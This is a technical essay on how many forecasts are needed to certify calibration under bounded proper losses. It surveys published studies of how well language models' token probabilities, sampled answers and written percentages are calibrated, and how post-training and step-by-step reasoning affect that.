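If the evaluator fixes the loss in advance, the regret per forecast is the average of ℓ(p, y) − ℓ(β, y) over the cases, and each term lies between −2 and 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, the average over T sampled forecasts falls more than ε below the true average with probability at most e^(−Tε²/8). A sample of 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² forecasts keeps this probability to at most δ, whatever the number of outcomes. The evaluator doesn't know the population's base rate β but can use the sample's instead, because no constant forecast has a lower loss on the sample, so the substitution never lowers the measured regret.

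For a list of L losses, allowing each one a failure probability of δ/L gives 8 ln(L/δ)/ε².

With two outcomes, covering every bounded proper loss takes almost the same number of forecasts as covering one. The regret at threshold v uses two of four tallies, with weights 2v and 2(1 − v). The tallies are the shares of events and of non-events with forecasts above v, and the same two shares below v. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of such a tally at all thresholds at once, with the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold. If no tally is off by more than ε/4 in the unfavourable direction, the regret at every threshold is off by at most ε/2. The weights in a mixture of V-shaped losses add up to at most 2, so the regret under any bounded proper loss is off by at most ε. The chance that any of the four tallies exceeds the ε/4 limit is at most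 4e^(−Tε²/8), so 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² forecasts are enough to keep that chance to at most δ.

| Losses covered, with δ = 5% | Forecasts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² | 2,400 | 9,600 | 60,000 |
| A list of 1,000 | 8 ln(1,000/δ)/ε² | 7,900 | 31,700 | 198,000 |
| A list of one million | 8 ln(1,000,000/δ)/ε² | 13,400 | 53,800 | 336,000 |
| All bounded proper losses, two outcomes | 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² | 3,500 | 14,000 | 87,600 |

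By these formulas, covering all bounded proper losses takes as many forecasts as covering a list of four losses. This is because thresholds on a line are a very simple class. As the threshold rises, forecasts drop below it one after another, so T forecasts allow at most T + 1 different sets of cases above the threshold, out of 2^T possible sets.

The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so none of these figures apply to it. A forecast may give almost no probability to an outcome that occurs once in a million cases, and most samples will miss the very large loss when it does occur. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner, 2019) shows that a form of calibration removes this problem for a single forecast over K outcomes. Under this condition, the outcomes given probability t must have an average true probability of t. Outcomes with stated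 probabilities below γ/K then have a total true probability below γ, so very large losses are rare. The sample needed to estimate the loss grows only with the square of ln K, whereas learning the whole distribution takes a sample at least proportional to K.

### The noise floor

With many outcomes, chance alone produces a noticeable regret. Suppose the K outcomes are equally likely and a model truthfully states 1/K for each of them every time. Under the loss in Luo and colleagues' lower bound, the model's regret per forecast is ½ Σ |nᵢ/T − 1/K|, where nᵢ is the number of times outcome i happens. Each nᵢ/T has a standard deviation of √(K − 1)/(K√T), and the mean absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up K such terms gives an average measured regret of about

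½ √(2(K − 1)/(πT)).

The worst loss for a sample is at least as bad as this one, so a perfect model's measured U-calibration error averages at least this much. To lower this bound to 0.02, the evaluator needs about 398(K − 1) forecasts, which is 398 for two outcomes, 1,194 for four, 39,400 for a hundred and 39.8 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

An evaluator can allow for the floor by simulating it. The usual method, consistency resampling, repeatedly draws artificial outcomes from the model's own forecasts and recomputes the error each time. This shows how large the error would be if the model were perfectly calibrated.

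### Exactly right or nearly right

Counting matching outcomes can detect errors well below the floor. Suppose a model again states 1/K for every outcome, and the evaluator wants to know whether this is exactly right or off by at least ε, where the error is the sum of the absolute gaps between the stated and true probabilities over all K outcomes. The evaluator counts the pairs of cases that have the same outcome. A pair matches with probability 1/K if the forecast is right, and with probability at least (1 + ε²)/K if it is off by at least ε. There are about T²/2 pairs, so the error adds at least about ε²T²/(2K) matches, while chance typically moves the count by about T/√(2K). The extra matches stand out once T is well above √(2K)/ε². Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that on the order of √K/ε² samples are enough for this test and that no other test works with fewer, up to constant factors.

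Under Luo and colleagues' loss, a regret of 0.02 corresponds to a total gap of 0.04. For that gap, √(2K)/ε² is about 8,800 with 100 outcomes and about 280,000 with 100,000 outcomes, far less than the floor formula gives.

No real model is exactly right, so a useful test has to pass models with small errors. Pair counts can't do this reliably. Suppose a model gives 10,000 outcomes equal probability, but one outcome is actually one percentage point more likely than stated and all the others are slightly less likely. The total gap between the stated and true probabilities is 0.02, and the probability of a match doubles from 1/10,000 to 2/10,000. If instead half the outcomes never happen and the other half are twice as likely as stated, the total gap is 1, but the probability of a match is the same 2/10,000.

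Another statistic could tell these two cases apart, but Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that every method for the general problem needs at least order K/log K samples, for fixed limits on what counts as a small and a large gap. The result also applies to regret, because this model's U-calibration error per forecast is always between half and twice the total gap. A certificate that tolerates small errors therefore needs a sample that grows almost in proportion to K, even for a model that always makes the same forecast.

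### Three outcomes and unrestricted forecasts

When there are three or more outcomes and the model may state any distribution over them, no finite sample is enough for a certificate. No published paper appears to contain the following argument for proper losses, so this section gives it in full.

The forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) at its centre. N forecasts, including (½, ¼, ¼), can be spaced evenly on a circle around that centre. A straight line can separate any one of them from the others. For (½, ¼, ¼), the line corresponds to a bet of 0.6 on outcome 1 at very slightly better than even odds. Every other forecast on the circle gives outcome 1 a probability below ½, so the odds can be set to make the bet attractive only at (½, ¼, ¼). Each of the other forecasts has a similar bet, which may pay different amounts for different outcomes but never loses more than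 1.

For any subset of the N forecasts, there can be a user who may either take the bets that belong to that subset or abstain. If this user trusts the forecasts, they will bet after each forecast in the subset and abstain after the others. Their concave function f is flat except around each chosen forecast, where it slopes down. The slopes can be equally steep however many forecasts are chosen, so for each of the 2^N subsets, some bounded proper loss responds to exactly the forecasts in that subset.

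Next, compare two populations in which the model makes all N forecasts equally often.

- In the calibrated population, outcomes follow the stated distribution, so no user has positive regret.
- In the miscalibrated population, someone has flipped a coin in advance for each forecast. After heads, the true distribution is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After tails, it is twice as far from the centre as the forecast, for example (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) instead of (½, ¼, ¼).

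In the second population, the user who bets only on the forecasts with heads loses 0.2 on average with each bet. For the bet on outcome 1, for instance, the average payoff is 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.6 × ⅔ = −0.2. Half the forecasts lead to a bet, so the user loses 0.1 per forecast. The base rate is close to the centre of the triangle, where the user would abstain and lose nothing, so the regret is about 0.1.

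The two possible true distributions average out to the stated one, so an evaluator can't tell the populations apart until a forecast repeats, as in the earlier coin-flip argument about swap regret. With N possible forecasts, this takes about √N cases. If N is a trillion, a sample of 100,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat. Since N has no upper limit, neither does the number of forecasts needed. Extra outcomes don't help, because the model can give them a probability of zero.

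Kleinberg and colleagues' convex program has this problem too, because it finds the worst loss for the sample. If no forecast repeats, the program can select exactly the cases in which the bets happened to lose, and it reports an error of at least about 0.23 per forecast for the calibrated model.

The argument fails with two outcomes because the forecasts lie on a line. The slope of f can then only fall from left to right, by at most 4 in total, so a loss that treats many separate forecasts differently from their neighbours can't respond strongly to each. On the circle, the slope points in a new direction at every forecast, so a strong response at one doesn't limit the response at the next. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a similar failure for swap regret with two outcomes. With a third outcome, the failure also occurs for ordinary regret.

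The closest published result seems to be a proposition about calibration error in *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats the gap between the true distribution and the forecast as a function of the forecast. If an evaluator assumes only that this function is continuous, it may switch between positive and negative arbitrarily fast. Lee and colleagues prove that under this assumption, for any sample size, a test that wrongly rejects calibrated models at most 5% of the time will miss some models at least 95% of the time, even though their calibration error is 0.1.

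The online guarantees still hold with three outcomes because they depend on how the forecaster draws its forecasts. An evaluator who has only a record of forecasts and outcomes can't rely on these guarantees.

### Few forecasts, few actions or smooth errors

Limiting the number of different forecasts makes the problem finite again. With N possible forecasts and K outcomes, every case falls into one of NK cells, one for each pair of forecast and outcome. After T forecasts, the absolute differences between the cells' observed and true shares add up to at most √(NK/T) on average. The error in the regret under any bounded loss is at most twice this sum, so about 4NK/ε² forecasts are enough for an average error of at most ε.

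N can be large even for coarse forecasts. There are 286 ways to divide 100% among four options in steps of 10%, and 176,851 ways in steps of 1%. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.8 million forecasts with 10% steps and 1.1 billion with 1% steps. If a model's forecasts are more precise than this, the evaluator can round them, but the certificate then covers only users who round the same way.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, instead restrict the users to those choosing among A actions. Each user divides the forecasts into at most A regions with flat boundaries, one for each action. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for these users if, in every such division, the average forecast in each region matches the outcome frequencies there. A user can then work out the average loss of a decision rule from the forecasts alone, and would not gain by adopting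 the rule of another user with A actions. For any one user, merging all the forecasts that lead to the same action leaves at most A distinct forecasts, which are fully calibrated and lead to the same decisions.

On the circle, a user with three actions can respond to only a few arcs. Each long arc contains many forecasts whose hidden errors nearly cancel, so this user's regret is close to zero when N is large.

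A user with A actions and K outcomes has AK utilities. Standard results in learning theory show that estimating the regret of all such users at once takes a sample of order AK/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The theorem in Zhao and colleagues' paper requires more, about A³K²/ε², because it covers losses on a different scale and adds up the estimation errors of the A regions separately. Their bound for a single region is consistent with the smaller figure.

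Zhao and colleagues tested their recalibration method on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. A hospital using the original forecasts to decide whether to treat would have had a much higher average loss than it expected from them, and recalibration nearly closed this gap. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories, the benefits were smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. We would expect this from the count, because √(AK/T) is about 0.27 with three actions (A), 1,000 categories (K) and 40,000 images for recalibration (T).

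An evaluator with enough data may still fail to find the worst user. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, show that this search is as hard as a learning problem that probably has no efficient algorithm when K is large. Zhao and colleagues search by gradient descent, which can miss the worst user. A search that finds no large regret is therefore weaker evidence than the sample size implies.

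Two papers from 2025 extend this approach to forecasts of several quantities, such as the returns on different assets. A risk-averse user's loss is not linear in these quantities, so knowing their averages is not enough to choose the best action. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, give methods for producing forecasts that protect such users. Their general bounds grow exponentially with the number of quantities, but only polynomially for some standard utility functions in economics. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) investigates whether exponential growth can be avoided for broader classes of losses. The problem doesn't arise with K separate outcomes, because expected utility is then always linear in the forecast.

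A third restriction is to assume that nearby forecasts have similar errors. Lee and colleagues measure this smoothness with a parameter s. When s = 1, the gap between the truth and the forecast changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between forecasts. The smallest calibration error that any test can reliably detect with T forecasts is then of order T^(−2s/(4s+K−1)). Detecting an error of ε therefore takes order

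ε^(−2 − (K−1)/(2s))

forecasts. For s = 1 the exponent is −2.5 with two outcomes, −3.5 with four and −6.5 with ten.

Their test, T-Cal, achieves this rate. It divides the set of forecasts into bins and multiplies the errors of every pair of different cases in a bin, much as rankECE does for neighbours in a sorted list. The test works even with few forecasts per bin. For an error of 0.05 with four outcomes and s = 1, the formulas give about 36,000 forecasts in 8,000 bins, an average of about 4.5 per bin.

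The usual binned estimate also squares each error, which can reverse the comparison between two models. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with two outcomes, the miscalibrated model's forecasts are too close to 50%, so the outcomes are more predictable than the forecasts imply and vary less by chance. With the best number of bins for T-Cal, the usual estimate is on average at least as high for a perfectly calibrated model as for this one.

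T-Cal seldom rejects a calibrated model, whether or not the smoothness assumption holds, but it is guaranteed to detect a miscalibrated one only if the assumption holds. The assumption is hard to check, and Lee and colleagues expect it to fail badly for some methods, such as decision trees trained on discrete features. When they applied T-Cal to image classifiers, they tested only the probability of each model's top answer, which reduces the problem to two outcomes.

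The table compares the restrictions at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The row for smooth errors is about detecting a calibration error of this size, and the other rows are about regret.

| Restriction | Order | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed loss | 1/ε² | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| A single constant forecast | K/ε² | 1,600 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Users with three actions | 3K/ε² | 4,800 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
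| Smooth errors, s = 1 | ε^(−2 − (K−1)/2) | 36,000 | 290 million | 10^67 |
| Forecasts in steps of 10% | NK/ε² | 460,000 | 370 million | 10^18 |
| None | – | No number | No number | No number |

### Why smoothness fails with many outcomes

Pooling nearby forecasts works only if the sample contains nearby forecasts. With K = 100 outcomes, there are about 10^29 forecasts that divide the probability equally among half of the outcomes. Two of these chosen at random typically share about half of their outcomes, so the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to about 1, half the maximum. Even if the error varies smoothly, its values at forecasts this far apart can be unrelated, in which case the evaluator must again wait for forecasts to repeat.

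Gopalan and colleagues prove that telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated requires a sample exponential in K, whether the evaluator uses the ECE or a smooth calibration error that covers all K outcomes together. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error* that the same holds for a natural version of the distance to calibration.

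Gopalan and colleagues propose a less strict measure, projected smooth calibration error. Someone using an image classifier might add up the probabilities of all the animal labels to judge whether a picture shows an animal. The error is low only if such sums are nearly calibrated for every possible set of labels. Estimating it to within α takes K^(O(1/α)) forecasts, which is polynomial in K for a fixed α. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would take about a million forecasts with four labels and 10^20 with a hundred. The researchers also show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can estimate the error in time polynomial in both K and 1/α.

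Other proposals weaken the criterion differently. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) weights the errors only by low-degree polynomials of the forecast, so the sample size needed for learning grows polynomially with the number of labels. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) replaces the full distribution with a shorter report. The number of bins then grows exponentially with the length of the report instead of with K, but users get only the information in the report.

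Bairaktari and Nguyen keep the full distribution but combine the errors differently. For each bin and outcome, they multiply the gap by the share of forecasts in the bin and raise the result to a power p. They then sum the terms and take the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the binned ECE. For any p above 1, they can recalibrate a model to an error of ε with almost no increase in its squared loss. This takes on the order of ε^(−2p/(p−1)) cases, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of outcomes. The exponent is −22 for p = 1.1 and −4 for p = 2, and it approaches −2 as p grows.

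A certificate needs fewer forecasts when the measure ignores rare ones. As p grows without limit, the measure becomes the largest single term. A bin with less than a share ε of the forecasts can't contribute more than ε, so at most 1/ε bins matter. But a model can spread its errors over many rare forecasts, as the miscalibrated model on the circle does. With 10,000 forecasts, each in its own bin, that model's error for p = 2 is only about 0.002, although one user loses 0.1 per forecast by trusting it.

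## What measurements of language models show

Every published calibration result for a language model depends on how researchers get a probability out of the model and how they score it, and both choices can change the result a great deal. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models and found that written percentages averaged 25 to 60 points higher than token probabilities on the same questions.

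### Ways of obtaining a probability

| Method | What the evaluator does | Event | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | Shows lettered options and reads the next-token probability of each letter | Which option is right | 4 or 5 |
| Whole-answer likelihood | Multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Which exact text comes next | Every possible text |
| "Is this answer true?" | Shows a proposed answer and reads the probability of "True" | The proposed answer is right | 2 |
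| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts matching answers | The most common answer is right | 2 |
| Written percentage | Asks the model for a number | The model's answer is right | 2 |

A language model's next-token distribution is a forecast over its whole vocabulary, so K, the number of possible outcomes, is in the tens of thousands. Lettered options reduce K to four or five, because each option is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models were less well calibrated when they had to write out an option's text instead of its letter.

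The likelihood a model assigns to a whole answer measures how probable the wording is, which can differ greatly from how probable the claim is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, but the sentence is false.

In the "is this answer true?" method, Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", then read the probability the model gives (A). They also train an extra output on the model to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that an answer sampled from the model will be right.

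Repeated sampling groups together answers that mean the same thing. If 35 of 50 samples answer "Paris" in some form, the estimate of the model's probability for Paris is 70%. When the true share is 70%, the chance error in this estimate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points with 50 samples and 14 with 10.

Prompts for written probabilities vary. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request after the answer to get an integer from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares written percentages with hedging phrases, option probabilities and repeated sampling on 1,000 questions per language.

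### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was close to calibrated on several multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, when it could see the lettered options. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the largest model chose too rarely.

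Their calibration curves pool all the options, so a question with four options contributes four yes/no forecasts. Their ECE uses only the most likely option, with ten bins holding the same number of forecasts each. Neither tests the whole distribution over options, and pooled yes/no tests can miss errors that cost a user money, as in the earlier example with nine epochs.

The output that estimated the chance of a right answer worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. After training on trivia, it had a Brier loss of 0.151 on new trivia questions but 0.431 on a task of filling in a missing word, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including the missing-word task, reduced the loss on that task to 0.108.

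In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. The training set was about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They then tested the model on multiplication and division questions, and on a separate set of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

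The table gives each method's regret, which is its published Brier loss minus the loss from always stating β, the accuracy on the test questions. Lin and colleagues also scored a constant forecast c, equal to the accuracy on the training questions. Its Brier loss is β(1 − β) + (c − β)². On the questions with several right answers, this loss was 0.341 and the gap between c and β was 0.311, so always stating β would have had a loss of 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244.

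| Probability | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, after training | −0.024 | 0.009 |
| Likelihood of the answer, without training | 0.130 | −0.042 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.093 | −0.029 |

Each method scored better than the base rate on one set and worse on the other, so each had a positive U-calibration error on at least one set.

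OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer options on a subset of MMLU were close to calibrated before post-training, the further training that turns a model of text into an assistant. They were significantly worse calibrated afterwards. The report's charts pool the probabilities for all four options. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

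### When ECE and the Brier loss disagree

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking chat models for written percentages could make up for the damage post-training does to calibration. They gave five models 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They compared several ways of asking for a percentage with estimating each model's answer distribution from ten samples per question. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often reduced the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4 on the science questions, the ECE was 0.219 from sampling, 0.201 when the model wrote one guess and 0.056 when it wrote four.

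The table shows the results for trivia, with two written guesses. The researchers adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling before computing the Brier losses.

| Model | ECE: sampled / written | Brier loss: sampled / written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.025 | 0.077 / 0.084 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.050 | 0.142 / 0.139 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.046 | 0.117 / 0.158 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.049 | 0.137 / 0.133 |
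| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.060 | 0.156 / 0.194 |

Written percentages have the lower ECE for all five models but the lower Brier loss for only two. The likely reason is refinement: for the other three models, sampling separates right answers from wrong ones better. The two methods can also give different answers to the same question, so differences in accuracy may play a part. (Tian and colleagues describe the gaps in their ECE as "(squared)", so it may not be comparable with the ECE in other studies.)

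Xiong and colleagues tested written percentages on eight datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. They also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. GPT-4 averaged 0.63, and percentages assigned at random would average 0.5.

A model can have a low ECE even when some users would lose by relying on its stated probabilities. In one test, GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning to answer a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of them right and wrote "100%" every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, and its Brier loss was 0.004 higher than if it had stated 93.6% throughout. But a user with a threshold just below 100% would bet on every answer and lose 0.064 per answer, whereas betting against every answer would have gained 0.064.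 The user's regret is the difference, 0.128 per answer, which is about 30 times the regret under the Brier loss. The forecasts also gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

On the same problems, the share of five GPT-3.5 samples that agreed was much more informative (AUROC 0.93) than a single percentage the model wrote (AUROC 0.55).

### Why training on a proper loss can produce calibration

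A model pretrained on the logarithmic loss would give calibrated forecasts if it reached the lowest possible loss, but no real model does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a much weaker condition is enough.

Relabelling a model's forecasts, such as changing every 70% to 60%, can lower a strictly proper loss if and only if the forecasts are miscalibrated. This follows from the split of the loss into calibration and refinement. A calibrated model's forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities.

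A neural network can't easily carry out every possible relabelling, so Błasiok and colleagues consider only gradual ones. These replace a forecast p with p + η(p), where η changes no faster than p does. Let G be the largest reduction in Brier loss that such a change can achieve for a yes/no event, and let c be the smooth calibration error. Then

c² ≤ G ≤ 2c.

Changing p to p + η reduces the squared loss by 2(y − p)η − η². The average of (y − p)η is at most c by the definition of smooth calibration error, so the average reduction is at most 2c. A reduction of at least c² is always possible. If η is chosen so that the average of (y − p)η equals c, adding cη to each forecast reduces the average loss by at least 2c × c − c² = c². If a changed forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end lowers the loss further. For example, if gradual relabelling can reduce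 a model's Brier loss by at most 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this condition. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a few extra layers could carry out a gradual relabelling, so a well-trained large network has probably already made any easy improvement of this kind. The condition concerns loss on new data, which may explain why some older image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly, were badly calibrated. Logistic regression can also be badly calibrated, because its forecasts must follow an S-shaped curve and it therefore can't make every gradual correction.

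The guarantee also does not cover all users. Even when the smooth calibration error is only 0.01, users with sharp thresholds can have much larger losses, as the earlier example with forecasts of 49% and 51% showed.

### Calibration of whole answers

Predicting the next token well doesn't obviously make a model calibrated about the meaning of its answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about relabelling to whole answers. Suppose a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that answer less likely. But it generates text one token at a time, so the adjustment has to begin with the first token. The model can make this adjustment easily only if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each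 answer.

This leads to three predictions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Post-training that doesn't use a proper loss can break this calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because it may not be possible to predict from the question alone what answer the reasoning will reach.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. For every question, they drew 50 answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the forecast probability that this group's answer was right.

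Nearly all the base models, even those with at most a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning led to poor calibration on the mathematics problems in both base and post-trained models.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. They gave five base models of different sizes a little extra training to predict their own distribution of final answers directly from the question. They did this for three styles of answer and measured calibration on the same school mathematics dataset. The models that learned this prediction well were also better calibrated. The comparison has only 15 points, and most of the poor results come from step-by-step reasoning, so it can't rule out some other effect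 of reasoning.

When base models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. This kind of underconfidence harms users. Suppose the most common answer always has a 70% share and is right 98% of the time. A user with a threshold just above 70% would bet against every answer, although the 98% base rate would lead them to bet on every one. The regret is 2 × (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.56 per answer. Unlike the harmless underconfident forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 in an earlier section, the 70% forecast doesn't lie between the base rate and the true frequency.

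Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with smooth ECE at a fixed smoothing width of 0.05. They state that this measure is at least the lower distance to calibration minus 0.05, and at most 21 times that distance. A value of zero therefore allows a distance of up to 0.05.

The results also cover only the most common answer. The researchers don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because there would be far too many possible relabellings for training to find them all. A user who needs the probability of the second most common answer therefore can't rely on these experiments.

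### What post-training changes

Many post-training methods reward a model for answers that people prefer or that are right. Such a reward can work like an improper score. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance, and the model gives A with probability a and B otherwise. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), which is highest when a = 1. Training then pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, although A has only a 70% chance of being right.

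Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing their raw scores by 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. The adjustment turns the distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) into about (0.68, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11). They warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single adjustment can't correct.

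Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers had trained only on the logarithmic loss. The third version had further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a proper loss, and it was less well calibrated than the other two. This supports the explanation based on proper losses, although the DPO stage changed the training data as well as the loss.

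A reward can also include a proper loss. Lin and colleagues suggested this in 2022 as a more principled alternative to their own training method, and Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models this way in 2025. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the model's stated probability. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

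The logarithmic loss doesn't have this second property. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but a model could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Bounded losses are therefore useful in training as well as in testing.

Other researchers train the token probabilities instead of a written number. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) uses the probability of the token that states the model's final decision and measures calibration with ECE.

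### Round numbers and high numbers

Xiong and colleagues found that most written probabilities were between 80% and 100%, though they don't give the exact share, and that the values were typically multiples of five. A model that used only these values would have five possible forecasts: 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and use them when they don't know or don't need an exact value.

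Training data can also restrict which percentages a model states. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 wrote a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training examples.

Rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest multiple of five does little harm, because it moves the forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points and raises the expected Brier loss by at most 0.0006. It also makes the true frequencies easier to estimate, because more forecasts share the same value.

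The concentration near the top of the scale is more serious. If every answer has a stated probability of at least 80%, a user with a threshold of 60% will rely on all of them. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases in which it should have expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain and in 80% when it had to choose a number. On the numerical scale, it tended to choose 5, meaning certain, whatever the case.

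In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the average written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. The ECE must be at least as large as this gap, because the average absolute error can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average error. The gap also implies a large regret. Suppose 15% of answers are right and the average written confidence is 75%. At least half the answers must then have a stated probability of 50% or more. A user who bets on these answers at even odds has a regret of at least 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.15) = 0.2 per answer. For any other accuracy with a gap of 60 points, some threshold gives a regret at least this large.

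Some replies contain no usable number. With one rewording of the prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of cases on one dataset and 4.6% on another. The study that reported this excluded prompts for which less than 80% of replies were readable. An evaluator who dropped only the unreadable replies would test the model on an unrepresentative subset of the questions.

A model's stated probability can also change when the evaluator asks again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked models to rate the same answers repeatedly. Claude's ratings for a given question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GPQA, this variation adds at least 0.127², or about 0.016, to the expected Brier loss. An evaluator could remove most of this added loss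 by averaging many ratings.

### Which losses the studies cover

| Study | Probability tested | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Option letters, probability of "True", trained output | ECE with ten equal-count bins, Brier loss, AUROC |
| Lin and colleagues | Written percentages, two token-based probabilities | Brier loss, average gap over equal-count bins |
| Tian and colleagues | Repeated sampling, written percentages and phrases | Binned ECE, Brier loss after temperature scaling, accuracy on the most confident answers |
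| Xiong and colleagues | Written percentages, repeated sampling | ECE, AUROC |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Smooth ECE with a width of 0.05 |

None of these results covers all bounded proper losses. The Brier loss is only one of them, and AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the answers, so it is the same whether a model states 60% and 70% or 98% and 99%. An exact ECE would limit every user's regret, but a binned ECE does so only for users who round the forecasts in the same way. Public benchmarks also use measures chosen in advance. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, uses root-mean-square calibration error, and ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, uses the Brier loss.

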